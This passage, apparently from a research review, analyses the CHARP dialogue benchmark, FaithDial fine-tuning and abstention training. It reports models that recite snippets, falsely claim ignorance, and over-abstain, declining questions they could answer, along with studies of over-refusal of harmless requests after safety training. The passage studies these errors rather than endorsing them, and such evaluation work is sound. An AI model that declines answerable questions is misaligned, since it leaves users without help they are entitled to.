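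The ranking test also leaves out false claims of ignorance, the error that matters most here. Its prompt permits the model to express uncertainty if the snippet does not cover a question, but none of the six replies claims ignorance, so the test cannot detect even a strong tendency towards misplaced fallback replies. CHARPEVAL weakens the case that FaithDial is the only source of attraction to irrelevant facts, but it provides no evidence about that error.

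### Training briefly on the new task

A little extra training could show how much of the recitation comes from the unfamiliar task. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed this method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* to find out why models fail on difficult test sets. Researchers take a model trained on the original dataset, train it further on a small number of examples from the difficult one, and then test it on new examples from both. If it does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If nothing changes, the weakness is more likely in the model. If it gets worse on the original test, the two datasets probably conflict.

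They found all of these outcomes with older models. In one natural language inference test, adding the words "and true is true" to the end of each hypothesis had misled the models. After training on 100 examples, one model recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost and still did well on the original test. Extra training barely helped with misspelled words, however.

Ghaddar and colleagues did not run such a test on CHARP, but others could, because they released the conversations under an open license. CHARP's pairs would even allow a more informative version than the original method. Researchers could train FLAN-base briefly on easy items alone, then test it on both halves using held-out conversations. If recitation largely disappeared from both halves while the scores on FaithDial held up, most of it had come from the unfamiliar two-fact snippets. Any remaining difference between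 the halves would be a better estimate of the difficulty of using earlier turns than the current differences of 13 and 8 points, because the model would at least have been trained to choose between the two facts.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model can recover for the wrong reason. They fine-tuned one model on 400 examples from a reading-comprehension test in which other researchers had added a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. This closed more than 60% of the gap, but the model's score on ordinary passages fell, probably because it had learned to ignore the last sentence. If CHARP usually puts the distracting fact first, a model could learn to ignore the first half of every snippet, so researchers would have to vary the order before training.

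They would also need to add unanswerable questions. A model trained only on CHARP items would learn that the snippet always has the answer, so it could stop falsely claiming ignorance without getting better at judging whether the answer is there. Liu and colleagues describe a similar limitation in test sets where one label is most common, since a model can succeed by always choosing that label. Testing the retrained model on the FaithDial team's 200 unanswerable questions would reveal the problem, because it would have stopped admitting ignorance on those too.

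## Comparing models trained on FaithDial with models only prompted

Ghaddar and colleagues had trained both FLAN-base and GODEL-base on FaithDial, so CHARP's results for those models can't show that the dataset caused their errors. To separate the dataset's effect from the model's own weaknesses, they tested two copies of the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They fine-tuned one on FaithDial and left the other as Meta had released it, with three example conversations in its prompt. They gave the same kind of prompt to two stronger models, Mistral AI's Mixtral and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

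These models date from 2022 to 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. The results are evidence of how training on FaithDial affected a small model of that period, but the scores provide little information about current systems.

The models were prompted to base the reply on the supplied knowledge and add nothing else. The prompt included no instruction for cases where the knowledge lacked the answer. Annotators then sorted the replies into the seven categories they had used for the smaller models. Each cell below gives the share on the easy half of CHARP, then on the hard half.

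| Kind of reply | Llama 2, fine-tuned | Llama 2, prompted | Mixtral, prompted | ChatGPT, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36% / 27% | 26% / 13% | 71% / 64% | 66% / 56% |
| Answers, but adds outside information | 0% / 0% | 34% / 37% | 18% / 14% | 18% / 13% |
| Repeats the whole snippet | 32% / 35% | 12% / 9% | 4% / 7% | 3% / 6% |
| Claims not to know, then repeats snippet content | 7% / 13% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 3% |
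| Gives only the irrelevant fact | 20% / 19% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 2% | 0% / 1% |
| Combines the facts wrongly | 4% / 5% | 7% / 9% | 4% / 9% | 5% / 9% |
| Wrong for another reason, such as severe hallucination | 1% / 1% | 21% / 32% | 2% / 4% | 6% / 12% |

Fine-tuning replaced one set of faults with another. The prompted Llama 2 added outside information or made a severe error in 55% of its replies on the easy half and 69% on the hard half. Fine-tuning cut both figures to 1%, but it raised the combined rate of recitation and false claims of ignorance from 12% to 59% on the easy half and from 9% to 67% on the hard half.

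On the cupcake question, where the fine-tuned copy claimed ignorance, the prompted Llama 2 correctly named chocolate icing and sprinkles.

### Did the model stop using the conversation?

Recitation and false claims of ignorance were common in the fine-tuned Llama 2 and rare in the prompted models. Ghaddar and colleagues conclude from this that after fine-tuning on FaithDial, language models very probably lose the ability to take the conversation into account.

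The top row of the table fits this conclusion badly. The fine-tuned Llama 2 was correct more often than the prompted one, by 10 percentage points on the easy half and 14 on the hard half. The hard questions depend on earlier turns, so a model that could no longer use those turns should not have doubled the prompted model's score.

The comparison depends largely on what counts as success. A reply that answers the seeker but adds information from outside the snippet breaks the rules of the task, yet it shows that the model understood the question. If the model instead repeats the whole snippet, the reply includes the answer but doesn't show that the model knew which part was relevant.

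| Replies counted as successful | Llama 2, fine-tuned | Llama 2, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 36% / 27% | 26% / 13% |
| Correct, or answers with outside information | 36% / 27% | 60% / 50% |
| Either of these, or repeats the whole snippet | 68% / 62% | 72% / 59% |

The middle row best supports Ghaddar and colleagues, since the prompted model addressed the seeker's message far more often than the fine-tuned one. But it did so on the easy questions too, which don't need the earlier turns. The better measure of how each model uses history is how much its score fell from the easy questions to the hard ones. In the middle row, the fine-tuned model lost 9 points, a quarter of its easy score, and the prompted model lost 10, a sixth of its easy score. Fine-tuning may therefore have weakened the model's ability to use history, but did not destroy it.

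The fine-tuned model became worse at choosing between the two facts in a snippet, whether or not the choice required the dialogue history. CHARP's annotators were also fairly tolerant of irrelevant facts if the reply first responded to what the seeker had said. When the seeker talked about painting a car salmon, ChatGPT called it a great choice and then mentioned that Michelangelo took four years to paint the Sistine Chapel. The annotators marked this reply as correct. The fine-tuned Llama 2 gave the same fact but introduced it with "Speaking of painting" and never mentioned salmon. Ghaddar and colleagues describe the ChatGPT reply as a rare case.

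### Evidence that FaithDial caused the false claims of ignorance

The causal argument is much stronger for false claims of ignorance. On the hard half, the two rates were 13% of 1,080 replies, or about 140, and 0% after rounding, or at most five. The two copies of Llama 2 started from the same parameters and answered the same questions, so a weakness in the original model can't by itself explain the gap.

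The comparison also makes it less likely that the error comes from models imitating the wizard's earlier disclaimers. CHARP's conversations come from FaithDial, so the earlier turns often contain statements such as "as a bot, I can't eat cupcakes." *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment that did not involve FaithDial. With its own earlier replies in the conversation, Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information at the last turn, when it should have answered. It completed 6% of 48 tasks, compared with 35% without those replies. In CHARP, however, the prompted Llama 2 received the same disclaimers as the fine-tuned copy and almost never claimed ignorance in this way, so the disclaimers weren't enough to cause the error.

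There is also a plausible mechanism. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that when a model is given a question beyond its knowledge, its errors tend to resemble the fine-tuning replies to other such questions. If those replies were "I don't know", the model could learn to output that. The parallel is loose, because FaithDial concerns what a snippet contains, not what a model knows. But a model that can't connect a question to its snippet might similarly fall back on what FaithDial's workers wrote when the two didn't match.

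Fine-tuning probably doesn't always make a model worse at unfamiliar questions. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier comparisons with prompting had used models of different sizes. Using the same model and number of examples for both methods, they found that fine-tuned models could generalize well to data unlike their training data. Ghaddar and colleagues also used the same model for both methods when they tested Llama 2, but they prompted it with three examples and fine-tuned it on about 18,000 wizard replies.

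The CHARPEVAL rankings by Ghaddar and colleagues support the same conclusion. With no examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B ranked the correct reply first on 18.8% of hard items before its developer trained it further to follow instructions, and on 46.9% after. Further training can make a model much better at identifying the correct reply, so the content of the training data matters.

### What else differed between the two copies

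The prompted Llama 2 is an imperfect control because the three examples in its prompt also came from FaithDial's training set, so the comparison is between a little exposure to FaithDial and a lot. Ghaddar and colleagues do not report whether any of the three was a fallback reply. If they had drawn the examples at random, the chance that none was a fallback reply would be about 59% if 16% of the wizard's replies are fallback replies (0.84³), and about 30% if a third are.

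Examples can strongly affect how often a model declines to answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) adjusted models' overall tendency to refuse by changing the strength of the instruction and the share of examples that declined to answer. If all three CHARP examples gave direct answers, the prompted models would have learned to do the same. If one was a fallback reply, the models had seen the pattern and still almost never claimed ignorance falsely, which is stronger evidence against FaithDial.

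The wording of the prompt may have had an even larger effect. FaithDial's workers had a rule for unanswerable questions, but the prompted models did not. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of a model's training prompts. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. A model that can admit ignorance may therefore do so only when the prompt asks it to. The prompted Llama 2 might have made more false claims of ignorance if its prompt had included FaithDial's rule.

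Ghaddar and colleagues also revised the instructions by trial and error until every model produced a reply that addressed the user's query. This selected against the errors they later counted, though it is a sensible way to get the best from a model. They could not adjust the fine-tuned copy's behavior in the same way.

The category favors the prompted models because it covers only claims of ignorance in FaithDial's fallback form. A plain "I don't know" would presumably count as wrong for another reason, a category that made up 32% of the prompted Llama 2's hard replies. Ghaddar and colleagues describe these errors as severe hallucinations. Most of them probably were, but we can't rule out from the table that some were plain claims of ignorance.

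The models may also have differed in how they chose words. The researchers say they wanted to minimize randomness in the prompted models, but the settings they used still sample from all possible next words according to their probability. Elsewhere they report using beam search, which looks for the most probable reply, in all experiments. If they used it only for the fine-tuned models, some of the prompted Llama 2's severe errors may have come from unlucky sampling. Sampling wouldn't easily explain why it almost never produced a fallback reply, since even moderately likely replies should sometimes appear.

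Finally, fine-tuning on one dataset changes a model's style. Razumovskaia, Vulić and colleagues (2023), in *Dial BEINFO for Faithfulness*, trained Flan-T5 on FaithDial and on TopiOCQA, a set of conversational questions with shorter answers. When they trained it further on FaithDial alone and tested it on TopiOCQA, its BLEU score against the human answers fell from 38.8 to 33.9, while the similarity of its replies to the source text rose slightly. They attribute the fall mainly to the longer replies the model learned from FaithDial. Much of the recitation in CHARP could be a similar change in style.

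Recitation can also arise without such training. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a method increased the influence of the supplied text during writing, and the model, asked about Madonna's songs, copied the text instead of answering. The comparison therefore supports a causal link between FaithDial and false claims of ignorance in fallback form, but it is weaker evidence that the ignorance rule caused the recitation.

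### The missing experiment

Even a perfect comparison of fine-tuning with prompting would measure only the combined effect of FaithDial's features. Researchers would have to train the same model on several versions of the dataset to separate the effect of the fallback replies from the effects of the paraphrasing requirement, the single-idea snippets and the rarity of questions that depend on earlier turns.

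| Training data | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| FaithDial unchanged | The baseline |
| As many replies left out at random as there are fallback replies | The effect of having less data |
| No fallback replies | Whether the model still claims ignorance, and what it writes instead |
| Fallback replies only where neither the snippet nor the earlier conversation has the answer | Whether annotators' mistakes taught the error |
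| Fallback replies cut down to the admission | Whether the added fact encourages recitation |

The researchers would exclude these replies as training targets but keep them in the dialogue history so that later turns still made sense. They would test every version on both halves of CHARP and on unanswerable questions.

The version without fallback replies would almost certainly reduce false claims of ignorance, but that alone would mean little, since a model rarely writes a formula it has never been taught. The new model's replies to the 13% of hard questions on which Llama 2 falsely claimed ignorance would be more informative. If it answered them correctly, the fallback replies had been preventing correct answers. If it recited the pizza fact without "I couldn't say", the fallback replies had only changed how the model introduced an irrelevant fact.

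Removing only the unjustified fallback replies would test the guideline better than removing all of them. If the model still falsely claimed ignorance, the guideline would be producing misleading data even when annotators followed it carefully. If the false claims disappeared, the problem would lie in cases like the heartbreak conversation, where the worker ignored an answer from the previous turn. Removing every fallback reply would probably undo some of the improvement on unanswerable questions that Dziri and colleagues reported, since a model that had never seen an admission of ignorance might go back to inventing answers.

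As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run this experiment. None, including CHARPEVAL, appears to have measured newer models' false claims of ignorance on CHARP.

Razumovskaia and colleagues did something close to one part of this comparison. They added four randomly chosen irrelevant snippets to each training example, so that the model would have to pick out the relevant one. They also added 10% more conversations in which every snippet was irrelevant and the correct reply was a request to clarify or rephrase the question. But they kept FaithDial's fallback replies and did not count how often the model falsely claimed ignorance.

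*Sufficient Context* (2024) describes a similar design for question answering. Researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples with retrieved documents. In one version they kept every answer. In two others they changed a fifth of the answers to "I don't know", one at random and the other only where the documents were insufficient. On questions from the Musique dataset, the model declined to answer 11.8% of the time before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it declined 0% of the time when trained on the unchanged answers, 1.2% when the changes were random and 2.2% when they were limited to examples with insufficient documents.

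A fifth of the training answers admitted ignorance, but the fine-tuned models rarely did, so a model doesn't necessarily repeat a pattern as often as it appears in the data. The difference between random and justified admissions was five answers in a test of 500 questions. The researchers kept the training checkpoint that gave the most correct answers, which may have favored models that seldom declined to answer. They did not report how many of the fine-tuned models' admissions were misplaced.

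An experiment on safety training shows how informative the full design could be. Models often learn to refuse harmful requests from replies that open with a stock refusal and then explain the reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned the same models on 256 such replies, with and without the stock sentence, then asked them harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% and 41% of the questions in two test sets when trained with the stock sentence, and with 71% and 60% when trained without it. Removing the sentence left the model's compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test and raised it from 2% to 6% on another.

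FaithDial's "I don't know, but" plays a similar role to "I'm sorry, but I cannot", so it may also become associated with superficial features of a question. Kim and Kim could delete the refusal phrase and keep a useful explanation, but deleting the phrase in FaithDial would often leave only a fact that nobody asked for. The table above therefore varies the phrase and the fact separately.

Counting the errors would now take fairly little effort. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark for conversations based on retrieved documents, includes an automatic judge that detects "I don't know" replies with over 97% accuracy. Its scoring gives such a reply zero when the documents contain the answer and full marks when they don't. If applied to CHARP, the judge should also detect plain admissions of ignorance that the fallback category misses.

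Two smaller tests would not require a new version of the dataset. Dziri and colleagues trained T5 on both Wizard of Wikipedia and FaithDial, and running both models on CHARP would compare two kinds of training data rather than compare training with prompting. Researchers could also add FaithDial's ignorance rule to the prompt of a model not trained on FaithDial. If the model then began to claim ignorance on CHARP's answerable questions, the rule could cause the error without the workers' replies.

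## Why automatic faithfulness scores missed the problem

The models that failed CHARP were close to perfect by FaithDial's own measures. The Critic flagged 0.3% of GODEL-base's replies to FaithDial's test conversations as hallucinated. It flagged only 0.6% of the model's replies on the hard half of CHARP, where human annotators judged 87% wrong. Most of the wrong replies made no claims that the snippet didn't support, so they weren't the kind of error a hallucination detector is meant to flag. But the Critic also missed errors it should have caught, and it flagged many correct answers.

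### What the Critic learned from

Dziri and colleagues trained the Critic, a RoBERTa-large model, on 34,000 pairs of snippets and replies. In 14,000 pairs, the reply was a hallucination from Wizard of Wikipedia. The other 20,000 replies were faithful. Most were workers' FaithDial edits, and the rest were Wizard of Wikipedia replies that workers had labeled as supported. The Critic never receives the conversation, so it can't detect that a reply ignores the seeker's question.

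The Critic's hallucinated and faithful training examples also differ in style, because the original wizards wrote the hallucinated replies and FaithDial's workers wrote most of the faithful ones. Fallback wording probably appears mostly among the faithful examples. If between 16% and 33% of FaithDial's wizard replies are fallback replies, they make up roughly 2,900 to 6,100 of the 20,000. The Critic may therefore have learned to treat "I couldn't say, but" as a sign of faithfulness, whatever comes next. This is an inference, but it would be easy to test by adding the phrase to hallucinated replies and counting how many the Critic stops flagging.

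The FaithDial team's results suggest that the Critic underestimates hallucination in FaithDial-style replies in general. Human raters judged 200 replies from each of eight versions of T5. For the three trained only on Wizard of Wikipedia, the Critic's estimate of the hallucination rate was about 9 percentage points below the human raters' in one case and within about a point in the other two. For the five trained on FaithDial, it was 15 to 20 points below. The version trained with InfoNCE had a hallucination rate of 1.4% according to the Critic and 19.9% according to the human raters. The gap could also arise because models trained on FaithDial make subtler errors, which are harder for a classifier to detect.

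The Critic also flags too few of the human-written replies. When Ghaddar and colleagues ran it on FaithDial's validation and test replies, it flagged 0.4%, while FaithDial's human validators had judged 5.6% of a sample of edited replies to be hallucinated. The Critic was 86.5% accurate on held-out data similar to its training data. If both datasets had the same mix of labels and the Critic almost never flagged a faithful reply, it must have missed about a third of the hallucinated replies in the held-out data.

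### Scoring the correct answers

One way to check a metric is to apply it to answers that people wrote to be correct. If those answers score worse than a model's wrong ones, a good score doesn't show that a model is doing the task well. Ghaddar and colleagues ran the Critic on CHARP's correct replies, and it flagged 16.0% of them. The table compares the correct replies with the six models' replies on the hard half.

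| Source of replies | Correct, according to people | Flagged by the Critic | BLEU | BERTScore, correct reply | BERTScore, snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARP's annotators | – | 16.0% | – | – | 69.9 |
| GODEL-base, fine-tuned | 13% | 0.6% | 18.7 | 67.6 | 81.7 |
| FLAN-base, fine-tuned | 10% | 1.9% | 22.0 | 70.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 27% | 3.7% | 17.2 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2, prompted | 13% | 54.0% | 8.0 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
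| Mixtral, prompted | 64% | 16.3% | 20.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 56% | 22.8% | 20.2 | 74.6 | 69.8 |

The snippet supports the claims about German bread and bakeries in the reply suggesting that the baker could move to Germany, but the baker and the reason for the advice come from the conversation. FLAN-base's reply lists the bakeries in both countries and contains nothing from outside the snippet. A correct reply that makes good use of the conversation is therefore more likely to look like a hallucination.

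Ghaddar and colleagues report that this happened to ChatGPT's reply about painting a car salmon. The annotators had accepted the reply, but the Critic flagged it, mainly because the snippet did not mention painting a car.

The Critic's label is defensible in cases like these because FaithDial's formal definition requires the snippet alone to support the reply. The 16.0% may therefore reflect a mismatch between that definition and CHARP's task as well as classifier errors.

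The Critic also missed errors that the definition covers. On the hard half, annotators found that 7% of GODEL-base's replies combined the snippet's facts into something wrong or contradictory, and another 1% added outside information. A snippet shouldn't entail a wrong combination of its own facts, so the Critic should have flagged most of these replies. It flagged only 0.6% of all replies, so it missed more than 90% of the faulty ones even if every flag was correct.

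Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that the Critic is too sensitive to word overlap. This would explain why it can miss a wrong combination of facts that reuses the snippet's words, and why it may reject a correct answer that uses different ones. They also think this sensitivity makes the Critic's hallucination rates for Mixtral and ChatGPT misleadingly high.

However, the Critic's totals for those two models are fairly close to the human judgments. Annotators found that 18% of Mixtral's hard replies and 25% of ChatGPT's either added outside information or were wrong for another reason, such as severe hallucination. The Critic flagged 16.3% and 22.8%. It therefore seems to give a rough idea of how often a prompted model departs from its snippet. The totals don't show how often the Critic and the annotators flagged the same replies, and they disagreed on the salmon reply.

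### Why recitation scores well on BLEU and BERTScore

To calculate BLEU for sequences of one to four words, let p₁ to p₄ be the share of the reply's sequences of each length that also appear in the human-written version. If the reply has c words and the human version has r, then

BLEU = 100 × min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4).

The middle factor lowers the score of replies shorter than the human version. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, but single replies show how the formula works. The correct reply to the cupcake question is "Oh, the most popular topping for cupcakes is chocolate icing and sprinkles." With punctuation and capital letters removed, four of the models' replies score as follows.

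| Reply | Human judgment | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "The most popular topping for cupcakes is chocolate icing and sprinkles." | Correct | 91 |
| GODEL-base: "The most popular topping for pizza is pepperoni." | Wrong | 33 |
| FLAN-base: the whole snippet, word for word | Wrong | 30 |
| Mixtral: "Chocolate icing and sprinkles are commonly used as toppings for cupcakes." | Correct | 25 |

The pizza reply outscores Mixtral's correct one because it shares the phrase "the most popular topping for" with the expected answer. ChatGPT's reply scores far higher because it happens to use almost the same words as the annotator.

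CHARP's annotators paraphrased as little as possible, so their answers share many words with the snippet. This raises the scores of models that copy it. FLAN-base scored 22.0 on the hard half, compared with 14.6 on the FaithDial conversations from which CHARP was made. It scored slightly higher than Mixtral, although people judged 64% of Mixtral's replies correct and only 10% of FLAN-base's.

BERTScore compares texts through numerical representations of their words, so a synonym can count as a near match. A reply that recites both halves of the snippet still resembles a correct answer taken from one half. On CHARP, BERTScore against the correct replies did rank Mixtral and ChatGPT above the other models, but only by a small margin, with both at 74.6 and FLAN-base at 70.1. On the original FaithDial conversations, where the human replies were themselves close paraphrases of the snippet, the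 order was reversed, with FLAN-base at 71.1, Mixtral at 65.9 and ChatGPT at 62.3.

Researchers treat a higher BERTScore between a reply and the snippet as better, but a correct reply in CHARP leaves out half of the snippet. CHARP's correct replies therefore scored lower (69.9) than GODEL-base's replies (81.7). A better target would be 69.9, which Mixtral and ChatGPT almost exactly matched. But a model can come close to that score and still be wrong most of the time, since the fine-tuned Llama 2 scored 69.1 and was correct only 27% of the time.

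Word-overlap scores can reward copying more than accuracy in other data too. In *Q²*, Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) labeled replies from two models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia as consistent or inconsistent with their snippets. One model's inconsistent replies had an average BLEU score of 7.5 against the snippets, higher than the 5.1 for the other model's consistent replies.

Dziri and colleagues found the same problem with eight metrics on BEGIN, the set of labeled model replies whose categories FaithDial borrowed. Supported replies generally scored higher than unsupported ones. But on the metrics that give a numerical score, unsupported replies that copied long stretches of the source scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased it. They did not test the Critic, but its errors on CHARP follow the same pattern.

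### How scorers treat admissions of ignorance

A plain "I don't know" makes no claim about the world, so it is hard to classify as either faithful or hallucinated. BEGIN puts such replies in its generic category, which it treats as preferable to unsupported claims, but the metrics it tested did not reflect this preference. The metrics based on similarity to the source gave generic replies a lower median score than unsupported ones.

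Adding a fact from the snippet improves a reply's score on such measures, whether or not the fact is useful. For example, "I couldn't say, but I know that pizza's most popular topping is pepperoni" shares most of a sentence with the snippet about toppings, while "I couldn't say" shares nothing with it. A developer who chose between models by these scores would therefore tend to pick one that gives fallback replies over one that plainly admits ignorance, even when the added fact is irrelevant.

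The Critic missed most of the models' false claims of ignorance on CHARP. These claims made up 12% of GODEL-base's replies on the hard half, and the Critic flagged 0.6% of all that model's replies, so at least 95% of the false claims must have passed. The same calculation gives at least 86% for FLAN-base and about 70% for the fine-tuned Llama 2. These figures don't show that the opening phrase helped the replies pass, since the facts that followed usually came from the snippet anyway.

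Honovich and colleagues' metric, Q², probably ignores such an opening. It picks out names and noun phrases in a reply, generates a question that each one answers, and checks whether the snippet gives the same answer. To leave out opinions, the researchers discard questions with "I" or "you" as the subject, which would normally include a question about what the bot knows.

In one example, from a conversation about giant pandas, the model replied that it wasn't sure but did know that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". The metric generated the question "What are they reliant on?", found the answer "conservation" in the snippet, and scored the reply 0 for that question. It detected the false claim, but the score would have been the same without the admission of ignorance. The model had been fine-tuned on Wizard of Wikipedia before FaithDial existed, so it did not learn this form of reply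 from FaithDial.

Other scorers have the opposite problem and give low scores to harmless conversational phrases. Researchers often measure faithfulness with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, point out that "I love American pancakes" does not follow from an encyclopedia entry, but people labeling dialogue usually disregard such remarks. They used the word "I" as a rough sign of a personal statement. In Honovich and colleagues' data, its presence barely correlated with the human labels (−0.03) but had a clear negative correlation with a large entailment model's scores (−0.40).

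Steen and colleagues corrected this by training a smaller model on examples to which they had added an opening phrase without changing the label. They used ten phrases, including "I am not sure but I do know that" and "I do not have information on this but", which are very close to FaithDial's fallback wording. With this extra training, the chance that a faithful reply would score above an unfaithful one rose by 4.2 percentage points on Honovich and colleagues' data. They did not report results for hedges separately, so the evidence that entailment models misjudge hedges is indirect.

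This training makes sense for detecting hallucinations, but it teaches the scorer to ignore whether an admission of ignorance is true. The scorer would learn to give "I am not sure but I do know that cupcakes usually have chocolate icing" the same score as the fact alone.

A more recent metric, FactScore, uses a language model to split a reply into claims and check each one against a source. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) used it to evaluate systems that answer questions from a television manual. One reply correctly said that the section provided mentioned turning on the TV with the power button but not by voice. FactScore split this into two claims and gave the reply 0.5 out of 1. Manuals rarely list what they leave out, so a metric that looks for supporting text can easily reject a true statement about an omission.

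Lewis and colleagues stopped using FactScore on their harder test set, where most questions had no answer in the manual. Human annotators instead labeled each "I don't know" as good if the manual section lacked the answer and bad if it contained it. Across 700 replies from seven systems, they found 172 appropriate admissions of ignorance and three mistaken ones. Mistaken admissions are evidently uncommon in some systems, but finding them requires checking the reply against both the question and the source.

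### GPT-4 Turbo as a judge

A language model used as a judge can make that comparison because it can read the whole conversation. Ghaddar and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the conversation, the snippet, the correct reply and the model's reply, and asked it to choose among the seven categories their annotators had used. The prompt included two examples for most categories. For the fine-tuned Llama 2's replies, the kappa between GPT-4 Turbo and the annotators was 0.89 on the easy half and 0.88 on the hard half.

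Kappa ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 across all six models. It was lowest for FLAN-base and GODEL-base, whose replies contained many of the errors that CHARP was meant to expose. Access to the correct reply also made the task easier than judging replies in ordinary use, where no correct reply is available.

Although overall agreement was high, GPT-4 Turbo tended to confuse false claims of ignorance, the category that matters most here, with the last category. The prompt described that last category as covering severe hallucination and other errors, including replies that contradict themselves. A reply that claims not to know and then gives an answer might seem to fit, which could explain some of the confusion.

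A calculation with the fine-tuned Llama 2's results on the hard half shows how little such confusion affects kappa. False claims of ignorance made up 13% of its replies. Suppose a judge agreed with the annotators on everything else but moved half of these to the last category. The two would then agree on 93.5% of replies. Given how often each uses each category, chance alone would produce agreement on about 24.3%, so

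kappa = (0.935 − 0.243) / (1 − 0.243) ≈ 0.91.

If the judge misclassified every false claim of ignorance, kappa would still be about 0.83, above the 0.8 that Ghaddar and colleagues treat as the accepted threshold. But the judge's labels would include no false claims of ignorance, and the share of replies in the last category would rise from 1% to 14%. A researcher who trusted those figures might conclude that fine-tuning on FaithDial had left the model with a hallucination problem, and look for the wrong remedy.

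GPT-4 Turbo was still a much better judge of CHARP replies than the Critic, and Ghaddar and colleagues reasonably recommend it over FaithDial's automatic metrics. On a sample of 110 items, the more expensive GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more closely, with kappas from 0.88 to 0.95. Both models are now old, and current ones may not make the same mistake, but to find out, researchers would need to report the judge's accuracy on false claims of ignorance separately from overall agreement. They could also replace the seven-way choice with two simpler questions: whether the reply claims not to know, and whether the snippet, read with the conversation, contains the answer, as it always does in CHARP.

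## Training large language models to say "I don't know"

Researchers also deliberately train large language models to admit ignorance so that they make up fewer answers. They rarely hire crowd workers for this. In most of the studies below, the researchers chose the wording of the admission themselves, and a program chose which questions to pair it with. These studies therefore provide no evidence about how annotators follow instructions, but they help show what models learn from replies that admit ignorance.

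Unlike a FaithDial model, most of these models answer from memory, so they have to judge whether their own answer would be correct.

### The standard recipe

Researchers call this kind of training abstention fine-tuning. Cheng, Sun and colleagues described an early version in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (January 2024). They had the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 answer each of 87,622 trivia questions from TriviaQA ten times. If all ten answers were correct, they labeled the question known and paired it with one of those answers. They labeled every other question unknown and paired it with a fixed sentence in which the model called the question "beyond the scope of my knowledge" and said it was not sure of the answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these pairs.

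The labels depend on how often the model must answer a question correctly for it to count as known. Under this strict rule, a question the model got right nine times out of ten counts as unknown. A looser rule produces a model that declines less often and gives more correct answers, but also more wrong ones.

Cheng and colleagues tested the model on 11,313 new questions, 45% of which the original model knew by the strict rule. After fine-tuning, the model declined to answer 84% of the unknown questions, compared with 54% for the original model when told to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. But the fine-tuned model also declined 43% of the known questions. Declining questions that the model could have answered is called over-abstention, and it is the counterpart of the false claims of ignorance on CHARP.

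Training on preferences reduced the problem. The researchers fine-tuned the model on half of the data and used the other half to build pairs of replies. The better reply was a correct answer for a known question and the admission of ignorance for an unknown one. A model trained to prefer the better replies answered 39.3% of all test questions correctly, compared with 28.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the share of questions it rightly declined fell from 46.2% to 38.6%.

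The source of the labels mattered too. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on labels based on which questions another model, Baichuan2, could answer, the share of test questions it answered correctly fell to 8.9%. They conclude that the labels should be based on the answers of the model being trained. But the Baichuan2 labels also marked more questions as unknown, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of marking the wrong questions as unknown from the effect of marking too many.

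### Declining unfamiliar kinds of questions

A model that has learned to judge whether it knows an answer should be able to do so on questions unlike those in its training data. An and Xu (2025) tested this in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions, then tested it on ParaRel and three other datasets. The table shows the share of questions it answered correctly.

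| Llama 3 | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 68.4% | 37.1% | 65.3% |
| Standard recipe | 40.5% | 26.3% | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Reward for well-judged confidence | 59.4% | 61.7% | 21.7% | 52.4% |

With the standard recipe, the model's score fell by 8 percentage points on ParaRel and 51 on SciQ. The model seems to have learned which ParaRel questions to decline, and then to have declined most questions of other kinds.

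The bottom row shows that training doesn't have to cause over-abstention on new data. For that version, An and Xu had the model write ten answers to each training question and mark each one "sure" or "unsure". They rewarded the model for marking an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten agreed in meaning, and "unsure" otherwise. They also rewarded it separately for correct answers. In testing, answers marked "unsure" counted as abstentions.

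Part of the improvement came from switching to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An and Xu also applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the same labels, which were based on how much the model's answers varied. The fine-tuned model answered 24.0% of TriviaQA correctly, and the model trained with reinforcement learning answered 47.3% correctly. A model that only imitates a fixed set of replies may therefore be more likely to pick up a habit tied to its training questions.

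The model that Cheng and colleagues trained on TriviaQA transferred better. It declined 98% of questions about invented entities, compared with 92% for the original model when they only instructed it to admit ignorance. But like the FaithDial team's 200 unanswerable questions, this test included no answerable ones, so it can't show whether the model also declines questions it could answer.

### Two kinds of hallucination

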